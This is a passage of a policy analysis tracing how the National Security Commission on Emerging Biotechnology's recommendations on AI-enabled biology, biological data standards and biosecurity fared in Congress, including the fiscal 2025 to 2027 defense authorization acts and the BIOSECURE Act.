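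Representative Stephanie Bice, one of the commissioners, offered a simpler version in June 2026. Her proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would add the initiative to the 2022 law itself. It names eight participating agencies, compared with thirteen in the Senate bill. The five it omits include Interior, which would sequence the organisms on public lands, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Leaving out the intelligence agencies is odd, because the coordination office would still have to assess national security and fill gaps in counterintelligence.

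Central control also has drawbacks for research. NSCEB concedes that the decentralized system "has its strengths", since scientists in different agencies pursue a wider range of projects. It says the office would coordinate the agencies and reduce redundant spending while they continued to run their own programs. The Senate bill adds some checks by having GAO start reviewing the initiative within three years and winding down the office after twenty, though that is a long time to keep an ineffective office.

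Congress could also coordinate agencies in smaller steps. The Congressional Research Service pointed to H.R. 1326, a bill the House passed in March 2025 that would require the Departments of Energy and Agriculture to work together on research. An agreement between two departments is easier to reach than a national strategy, but it would do little to coordinate data that a dozen agencies hold.

The objection about money is harder to answer because the request came out just as the administration was cutting research. NSCEB says it worked on the report until February 2025, later than the completion date BioCentury gave, but even then the commissioners could not have known how far the cuts would go.

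They responded mostly in how they described the money, saying it would "unleash more private capital" and that government should not create "a sluggish bureaucracy". That may reassure people who dislike large government programs, but it does not explain who would carry out a $5 billion research challenge if universities were losing the scientists. The new money would also achieve little if Congress took it from existing research budgets, and the commission can't guarantee that Congress would add it to stable funding instead.

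A law can require the President to appoint a director, but the office also needs staff, and the law cannot easily make the President listen to the director. According to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security at the end of Biden's term, but staffing cuts then depleted that expertise. By August 2026 the Trump administration was trying to rebuild it, partly because officials feared that AI would make deadly pathogens easier to create.

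### The bill in Congress

Senators Young and Padilla introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, S. 1387, on April 9, 2025, the day after the final report came out. The bill would give the President 180 days to set up the office and would authorize $132 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030. The commission had budgeted $32 million for the office. The other $100 million is probably for the bill's work on regulation, since the commission listed the same amount for simpler regulation.

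The bill's schedule doesn't match the commission's urgency. The first national strategy would be due two years after the bill became law. Even if Congress enacted the bill in December 2026, the strategy could arrive as late as December 2028, eight months after the commission's three-year deadline for action.

Progress has been slow. The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which held a hearing on March 19, 2026, according to *National Biotechnology Initiative Act of 2025*, a page on the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us. In August, another tracker, Modern Action, still listed that hearing as the latest action. The House version, H.R. 2756, has to get past more committees, as it went to the Science Committee and four others, according to a page of the same title on the site Policy Soup.

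In May 2026, NSCEB listed 19 sponsors from both parties for the House version, but only Young and Padilla for the Senate version. Both versions have the same January 2027 deadline as the Web of Biological Data bills.

### What the White House has done without it

On November 24, 2025, the administration launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. The Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2025) describes it as a national initiative, led by the Department of Energy, to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The mission overlaps with the commission's plan to use the department's laboratories and computers for biology, but it covers science in general, so biologists will have to compete with other fields for attention. It also does not give anyone responsibility for biotechnology policy.

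The November 2026 policy on DNA screening gives NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, some of the work that the commission had intended for its proposed new biosecurity entity, but not the $1.04 billion.

The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (2026) reported in July that two new White House documents could disrupt the government's choice of which scientists and projects to fund. This could help or hurt the commission's plans. A coordination office would have been the obvious place to argue for biotechnology in those funding decisions.

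By the commission's own count, executive actions had included nine of its recommendations by January 1, 2026, and that number had not changed by August 1. Over the same months, the number of provisions signed into law rose from 21 to 26. These counts don't measure how much of the $15 billion Congress has provided.

The House BIOTech Caucus, which Bice leads with Representative Chrissy Houlahan (Democrat, Pennsylvania), may take over promoting the coordination office in the next Congress. Its first group of endorsed bills included the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, according to NSCEB's March 2026 newsletter.

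## What entered the defense authorization acts

Congress has written several of the commission's defense proposals into the annual defense authorization acts, while most of the commission's bills for civilian agencies have stalled. The act for fiscal 2025 created a pilot program on AI in biotechnology. The act for fiscal 2026 required the Defense Department to make some of its biological data usable by AI. Congress has not finished the act for fiscal 2027, which could include the first rule on the biological risks of AI models.

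### Fiscal 2025: the sandbox becomes a pilot program

In the fourth AI paper, staff suggested a public-private "sandbox" in which the Defense Department could try out uses of AI in biotechnology. Within a year, Congress enacted a very similar provision, recorded as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 236* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Section 236 requires the Secretary of Defense to run a pilot program that develops and demonstrates near-term uses of AI for biotechnology related to national security.

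The Secretary must work through at least one public-private partnership. The department may let its partners use a military laboratory to check an AI model's predictions by experiment, and may give them computing power and data storage. The partners must reimburse the department for all of this.

President Biden signed the act on December 23, 2024, so the pilot had to start by December 23, 2025. It ends five years after it starts. The first report to the defense committees was also due on December 23, 2025, so it might describe a program that had hardly begun. Later reports are due every other year, and a year before the pilot ends, the Secretary must explain how the department could make it permanent.

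The section does not mention the commission, but the Senate Armed Services Committee linked the two the following year. NSCEB's *SASC Recognizes Importance of Biotechnology in Shaping Conventional Warfare* (2025) lists an extra $5 million in the committee's next bill under the label "NSCEB Recommendation AIxBio Sandbox". The commission's final report does not recommend a sandbox, probably because Congress had already enacted one as a pilot.

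Funding was a problem from the beginning. Section 236 does not authorize a particular sum, and fiscal 2025 was the first year that the military spent entirely under a continuing resolution, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Such a resolution mostly extends the previous year's funding, which makes it harder to start new programs.

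The reports must cover cybersecurity, data, collaboration and the prospects for using the technology in the field, but they need not cover whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. That is a missed opportunity, because staff had asked in their third AI paper for safe, systematic methods of testing design tools for such risks, and a program with access to military laboratories could have developed those methods.

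Section 236 enacts only one of the eleven options in the fourth paper. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the near-final text of the fiscal 2025 act included the BIOSECURE Act, a bill against certain Chinese biotechnology companies, but negotiators cut the bill at the last minute.

### Fiscal 2026: the first act after the final report

The Armed Services Committees finished their bills for fiscal 2026 three months after the commission's final report. Breaking Defense reported in *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills* (2025) that both versions included many of the report's recommendations. House members sometimes cited the recommendations directly. The House Armed Services Committee's *CITI En Bloc One* (2025), a log of amendments, lists an amendment on scholarships for biotechnology students as corresponding to a numbered commission recommendation.

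As in 2021, negotiators worked out a compromise text and attached it to another bill. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* records that the House passed this text 312 to 112 on December 10, 2025, and the Senate passed it 77 to 20 on December 17. President Trump signed it the next day as Public Law 119-60.

### Section 245: biological data for AI

The most important result for AI is Section 245, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 245* reproduces. It gives the Secretary of Defense one year to "develop and implement" requirements for biological data from research that the department funds entirely. Researchers would have to collect and store the data so that it is easier to use with AI and other advanced computing methods.

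The requirements apply only to a "qualified biological data resource", which the Secretary defines. The definition must use one or more of these criteria: the type of data, the size of the dataset, the amount of federal funding for the research, the sensitivity of the data, or anything else the Secretary considers appropriate. Most small laboratories could be excluded if the Secretary bases the definition on size alone rather than on type.

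The Secretary must also provide:

- guidance on how to describe the quality of a dataset, including how usable and complete it is and how well it works with other data
- several levels of cybersecurity and access control for stored data
- exceptions, including for data that may affect national security
- protection for the privacy of individuals

Before deciding, the Secretary must consult the military departments, their research laboratories, and companies and academics who have received research funding from the department, so that the rules are not too burdensome. The Secretary must also review existing federal standards and adopt them where appropriate.

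The provision started as Section 1521 of the House Armed Services Committee's draft, where it had the same title, "Biological Data for Artificial Intelligence", and sat among the information technology provisions. Negotiators moved it to the part of the act on research. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026), an analysis for government contractors, lists Section 245 as new and absent from both chambers' drafts, which is wrong at least for the subject. The shared title does not show how much of the wording negotiators changed.

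The idea behind both sections is recommendation 4.1b of the final report, which was much broader.

| | Recommendation 4.1b | Section 245 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | NIST | Secretary of Defense |
| Whose data | Large datasets from federally funded research | Data from research the Defense Department funds entirely |
| Sharing | Data available to others within a year of collection | No duty to share |
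| Time allowed | Two years to write the definition, three to put it into practice | One year for both |

The word "entirely" in Section 245 could exclude a lot of research. Suppose a university laboratory measures how thousands of enzymes respond to heat, using $900,000 from the Army and $100,000 from the National Science Foundation. The section would not apply, even though the Defense Department paid for nine tenths of the work. Congress may have wanted to avoid imposing military rules on research that other agencies help to fund. A small second grant can therefore exempt a project from the law, although the department could probably set similar terms in its own grants.

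The lack of a duty to share matters even more, because the commission wanted data that many researchers could combine to train better models. Under Section 245, a laboratory could keep well-organized data on a server that nobody outside the department can reach. Some of that data should stay private, but for the rest, good storage is only part of what the commission requested.

Section 245 could also add to the confusion the commission complained about. Under the *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act*, NIST would write its own standards. If the Defense Department finishes first and NIST later chooses a different format, researchers will have to follow two standards. The instruction to adopt existing federal standards helps only if those standards exist before the department writes its own.

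The section is better on safety than its title suggests. Its levels of access control resemble those in the Web of Biological Data bill, and the department could use them to restrict the virus data that worried Hopkins and colleagues. But Congress did not mention pathogens, and the Secretary could design the levels solely to prevent espionage.

### Whether the Pentagon has carried it out

The Secretary's deadline is December 18, 2026, so as of December 5 the department is not late. The commission's announcements contain no evidence that the department has issued the requirements. In two June press releases on the next defense bill, NSCEB praised the progress made in fiscal 2026 but did not mention any new rules for data. This omission is weak evidence that the department had not issued them, because the releases were about new legislation and the department still had six months left.

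Section 245 does not require a report to Congress, unlike the pilot program in the fiscal 2025 act, so the department could miss the deadline without having to explain why. Outsiders would probably learn of any new requirements when they appeared in grant and contract terms. The commission will close on December 31, thirteen days after the deadline, so it will have little time to check whether the department met it.

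### A management office, a strategy and ethical guidelines

The act also provides for a Biotechnology Management Office in the Defense Department. The Senate committee had proposed the office, to be led by a senior official with relevant experience, and Breaking Defense noted that the House bill had no direct equivalent. McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) lists overseeing the department's biotechnology research and development among the office's tasks.

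The office is a small version of the White House coordination office the commissioners wanted. The Defense Department now has a leader for biotechnology, but that person cannot tell NIH or the Department of Energy how to store their data.

Both committees also wanted a biotechnology strategy. In the House, Houlahan's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* would have given the Secretary a year to submit one. According to NSCEB's July 2025 release, the Senate version would have required the department to plan a network of factories, revise product specifications that exclude biological materials, prepare advance purchase agreements, and include biotechnology in wargames. It would also have required a plan for a research challenge on making biology predictable to engineer, a modest start on the most expensive item in the commission's request.

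The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* confirms that the final act requires a strategy. The summary lists three other biotechnology provisions: the management office, support for biobased products in military requirements, and programs to expand manufacturing and innovation.

That list does not include ethics. The Senate committee's Section 233 would have required guidelines on the "ethical and responsible" development and use of biotechnology in the armed forces, and the House had similar language. Agreement between the two committees usually helps a provision survive, but the summary covers only highlights, so it does not show whether this one did. The guidelines would concern the military's own conduct and would not necessarily cover what an outsider could do with an AI model that the military had helped to develop.

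*Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA*, from the National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies, connects these provisions to the commission's warnings about China and describes them as an attempt to establish "enabling structures". That description is fair, because an office and a strategy can make later programs easier to run, but neither produces data or a better AI model by itself.

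### The BIOSECURE Act

Section 851, a revised BIOSECURE Act, is the provision with the most immediate effect on companies. Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law* (2026) explains that federal agencies may not sign, extend or renew a contract with anyone who uses equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern" to carry out that contract. The law also restricts federal grants.

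Negotiators dropped the earlier bill despite its strong support, partly because critics thought it gave the targeted companies too little chance to defend themselves. Morrison Foerster credits Senator Bill Hagerty with reviving the proposal through an amendment to the Senate's defense bill in July 2025. Baker McKenzie says Congress clarified important parts of the text but kept the same basic prohibition.

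The Office of Management and Budget must publish its first list of companies by December 18, 2026, a year after enactment, and review it at least annually after that. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the listed companies will fall into three categories with different procedures. One category is companies on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The department controls its own list, so its decisions will also affect purchases by civilian agencies.

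Congress also made an exception for Medicaid. McGuireWoods Consulting notes that a drug manufacturer can stay in the Medicaid rebate program even if the new restrictions on Chinese suppliers prevent it from signing a supply agreement with the Department of Veterans Affairs. Without this exception, the restrictions might have affected drug coverage for low-income Americans.

Section 851 is part of the commission's plan to slow China down, and it affects AI indirectly. Laboratories use commercial instruments and services to make many of the measurements used to train biological AI models. If a laboratory with a federal contract got these from a listed company, it would have to find another supplier, perhaps at a higher price, but a foreign company would see less American data. The law does not address American models that could help someone design a pathogen.

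### The intelligence provisions

The act also sets separate rules for the intelligence agencies. The table of contents of Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists a subtitle on biotechnology with six sections, 6611 to 6616. They cover senior officials for biotechnology, sharing intelligence on foreign threats, hiring, protecting American biological data, buying synthetic DNA made in the United States, and gaps in knowledge about Chinese investment. Section 6703 bars contracts with certain Chinese military companies, and section 6708 calls for a National Intelligence Estimate of China's advances in biotechnology.

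These sections match the commission's requests for better intelligence and senior leadership fairly closely. The estimate could be especially useful if it compares Chinese and American biological AI models. GovWin says the estimate will cover AI-enabled biotechnology. But it also gives the title of Section 6616 as a strategy for "AI gaps", where the act has "intelligence gaps", so its account of AI's role in these sections needs checking against the full text. Such estimates are often classified, so the public may not see this one.

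The section on synthetic DNA is about where the DNA comes from. Its title does not mention screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and the White House's screening policy came out eleven months later.

### The $5 million additions

The Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2026 also included some money for the commission's ideas. NSCEB's release lists additions of $5 million for AI-ready biological data in each of three research programs and the $5 million for the sandbox, for a total of $20 million. That is a small part of what the commission wanted for data standards alone. The same committee added $157 million for one synthetic biology laboratory at the Naval Research Laboratory.

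Even so, $5 million could pay for a useful trial that converts a few existing datasets to a common format, measures the cost, and gives the Secretary some evidence of how burdensome the Section 245 requirements would be.

It is unclear whether negotiators kept these additions, which were entries in the Senate committee's funding table. The House committee's summary of the final biotechnology provisions does not mention them. Even if negotiators kept them, appropriators would still have had to provide the money, so the additions show only that the Senate committee supported the work.

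### Fiscal 2027: what the committees proposed

The two committees took different approaches in June 2026. NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026) lists ten provisions in the House committee's bill, most intended to develop or use biotechnology. They include research prizes, small factories the military could deploy abroad, a new treatment for uniforms, and wastewater monitoring for pathogens at some bases.

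The House provision closest to the commission's AI program is Section 232 of the committee-reported bill, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Congress, 2026). It would create a pilot for cloud laboratories, at least one of which must focus on biotechnology. The House's fiscal 2026 bill included only a feasibility study of such laboratories. NSCEB's description of the pilot does not mention checks on customers or samples, which Hopkins and colleagues had wanted before any national network opened.

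NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026) lists only two biotechnology provisions in the Senate committee's bill, and both impose restrictions. Section 882 would stop certain organizations that work with the Defense Department from giving sensitive information on synthetic biology to foreign entities of concern. The section's title in Congress' *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) calls these organizations defense contractors.

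Section 1654 is more important for the dispute over safeguards. It would require the Secretary to develop a framework to evaluate and reduce the biosecurity risks of AI models, and would bar the department from buying models inconsistent with that framework. The commissioners had not recommended anything like this, but NSCEB included the section among the provisions it welcomed.

The proposal is a partial version of the mandatory testing that the four biosecurity organizations requested in 2024. Under Section 1654, a company could release a dangerous model to the public and lose only its sales to the Pentagon. The threat of losing those sales could still influence large developers, especially if other buyers adopted the same framework. It would have less effect on university laboratories that give their design tools away, and a ban on buying models might not cover free downloads.

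In its report, the Senate committee also instructed the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank, to give a briefing on biotechnology in the United States and rival countries, in coordination with the new Biotechnology Management Office. It instructed Congress's auditor to examine whether military specifications put biological products at a disadvantage.

### The floor amendments

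House members then tried to add the commission's civilian proposals. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists thirteen amendments and matches them to its recommendations. Four are relevant to AI or the data it needs:

- Amendment 466 would create the National Biotechnology Coordination Office.
- Amendment 447 would have the Department of the Interior sequence organisms on public lands.
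- Amendment 430 would establish a NIST research program on measuring engineered biology.
- Amendment 1233 would make the federal cybersecurity agency treat genetic data systems as critical infrastructure.

The list records who submitted each amendment but not whether the House adopted it. Nobody on the list proposed adding the Web of Biological Data Act or the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act, the two bills that would do the most for the data AI models need. Supporters may have wanted the Science Committee to consider the bills first, or they may have run out of time, since members introduced the Web bill only on June 11.

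### Where the fiscal 2027 bill stands

The House passed its bill on July 22, 2026 by 216 votes to 212. Party disputes over other subjects explain the narrow margin. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that most Democrats opposed the bill because of the war in Iran, and that Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before for the same reason. House Republicans also arranged to attach a bill on voter identification, which had stalled in the Senate.

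POGO (2026), a group that monitors government spending, wrote on September 18 that the motion to bring the Senate bill to the floor had failed. The vote was 50 to 46 in favor, but such motions usually need 60 votes. POGO expected the two chambers to start negotiating and said the Senate might rely on its committee's text.

The fiscal 2027 bill does not seem to have become law by early December. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists the House's own documents but no compromise text. This timing is not unusual, since the fiscal 2026 compromise appeared on December 8 last year and became law ten days later. But if the chambers do not finish before the current Congress ends in early January, the next one will have to start with a new bill.

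The table summarizes the main proposals. "Pending" means a committee put the provision in its bill, and "submitted" means a House member offered it as an amendment.

| Proposal | Provision | Fiscal year | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIxBio sandbox (fourth AI paper) | Section 236, pilot program | 2025 | Enacted |
| Limits on Chinese suppliers | BIOSECURE Act | 2025 | Dropped |
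| The same | Section 851, revised BIOSECURE Act | 2026 | Enacted |
| Standards for AI-ready data (4.1b) | Section 245, for research the Defense Department funds entirely | 2026 | Enacted |
| Money for AI-ready data and the sandbox | Four Senate committee additions of $5 million | 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Senior leadership for biotechnology (1.2a) | Biotechnology Management Office | 2026 | Enacted, for the Defense Department |
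| Better defense planning and purchasing (3.2) | Biotechnology strategy | 2026 | Enacted |
| Ethical military use | Senate Section 233 and similar House language | 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Better intelligence on rivals (3.3) | Sections 6612, 6616 and 6708 | 2026 | Enacted |
| Cloud labs (4.1d) | House Section 232, pilot program | 2027 | Pending |
| Biosecurity framework for AI models (not a commission recommendation) | Senate Section 1654 | 2027 | Pending |
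| National coordination office (1.1a) | House amendment 466 | 2027 | Submitted |
| Sequencing public lands (4.1c) | House amendment 447 | 2027 | Submitted |
| Web of Biological Data (4.1a) | None; separate bill | – | Pending outside the NDAA |

### Whether jurisdiction explains the pattern

One explanation for these results is that the Armed Services Committees can pass only what lies within their jurisdiction. Much of the table fits this explanation. The commissioners wanted NIST to set data standards for the whole government and wanted an office in the White House, but Congress enacted the standards for the Defense Department alone and created the office in the Pentagon. The thirteen House amendments, as NSCEB describes them, would give work to civilian departments such as Energy, Commerce, State and the Interior, and none would put the Defense Department in charge of anything.

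But the explanation is too strict, because defense authorization acts also carry provisions that reach beyond defense. The BIOSECURE Act, which covers civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon, became law through the NDAA. The fiscal 2026 act also has divisions on the State Department and the Coast Guard. House leaders tied the voter identification bill to the fiscal 2027 bill even though it had less to do with defense than any of these.

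Congress can use the NDAA for almost anything if enough of its leaders agree. How much agreement a proposal needs depends partly on jurisdiction. The Armed Services Committees can write a rule for the Pentagon's data themselves, while a rule for NIH's data would normally need the support of other committees, any of which might object. The BIOSECURE Act got that support after years of lobbying and a failed attempt, but the coordination office has not so far.

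### Whether Congress preferred promotion to oversight

Another explanation is that Congress wanted to promote AI-enabled biology and was reluctant to regulate it. The fiscal 2025 pilot supports this, since the Secretary must report on the benefits of AI in biotechnology but not on its potential for misuse. Section 245 makes data easier for AI to use and leaves the safeguards to the Secretary. Jurisdiction cannot explain these choices, because the committees could have required safety tests for models the department develops or buys.

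Congress included general oversight of AI in the fiscal 2026 act but had not yet written a specific rule about biological misuse. GovWin lists a security policy for the whole Defense Department, a common framework for assessing AI models, and security standards for the AI systems the department buys. The Institute for Law & AI highlights a new committee of senior officials that will make policy on evaluating advanced AI and managing its risks.

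The House bills for fiscal 2026 and 2027 would also prohibit defense funding for gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous or transmissible. Section 1654 in the Senate would address the same concern about AI models.

Cost and jurisdiction seem to have obstructed the commission's proposals for promotion as well as those for oversight. The Independence Investment Fund would mostly help companies, but it is still only a submitted amendment, and the $5 billion research challenge appeared in the Senate's bill as a plan. A preference for promotion in Congress would not explain why these large spending proposals did not do better.

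The commission's own choices help explain why the provisions tied to it contain little oversight. Members of Congress who drew ideas from its final report found detailed proposals for data, laboratories and offices, but none for testing AI models for pandemic risks. The Senate committee went further than the report when it proposed a rule on such testing. The scarcity of oversight in the provisions is therefore poor evidence of what Congress would have accepted.

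Jurisdiction explains more of the pattern than a preference for promoting the technology does, but the fiscal 2027 negotiations offer a better test. The cloud laboratory pilot and the AI biosecurity framework both concern the Defense Department's own activities, and each comes from only one chamber. If jurisdiction is the main obstacle, both should have a reasonable chance. If negotiators keep the pilot and drop the framework, the evidence for a preference for promotion will be stronger, though a single hurried bargain could have other causes.
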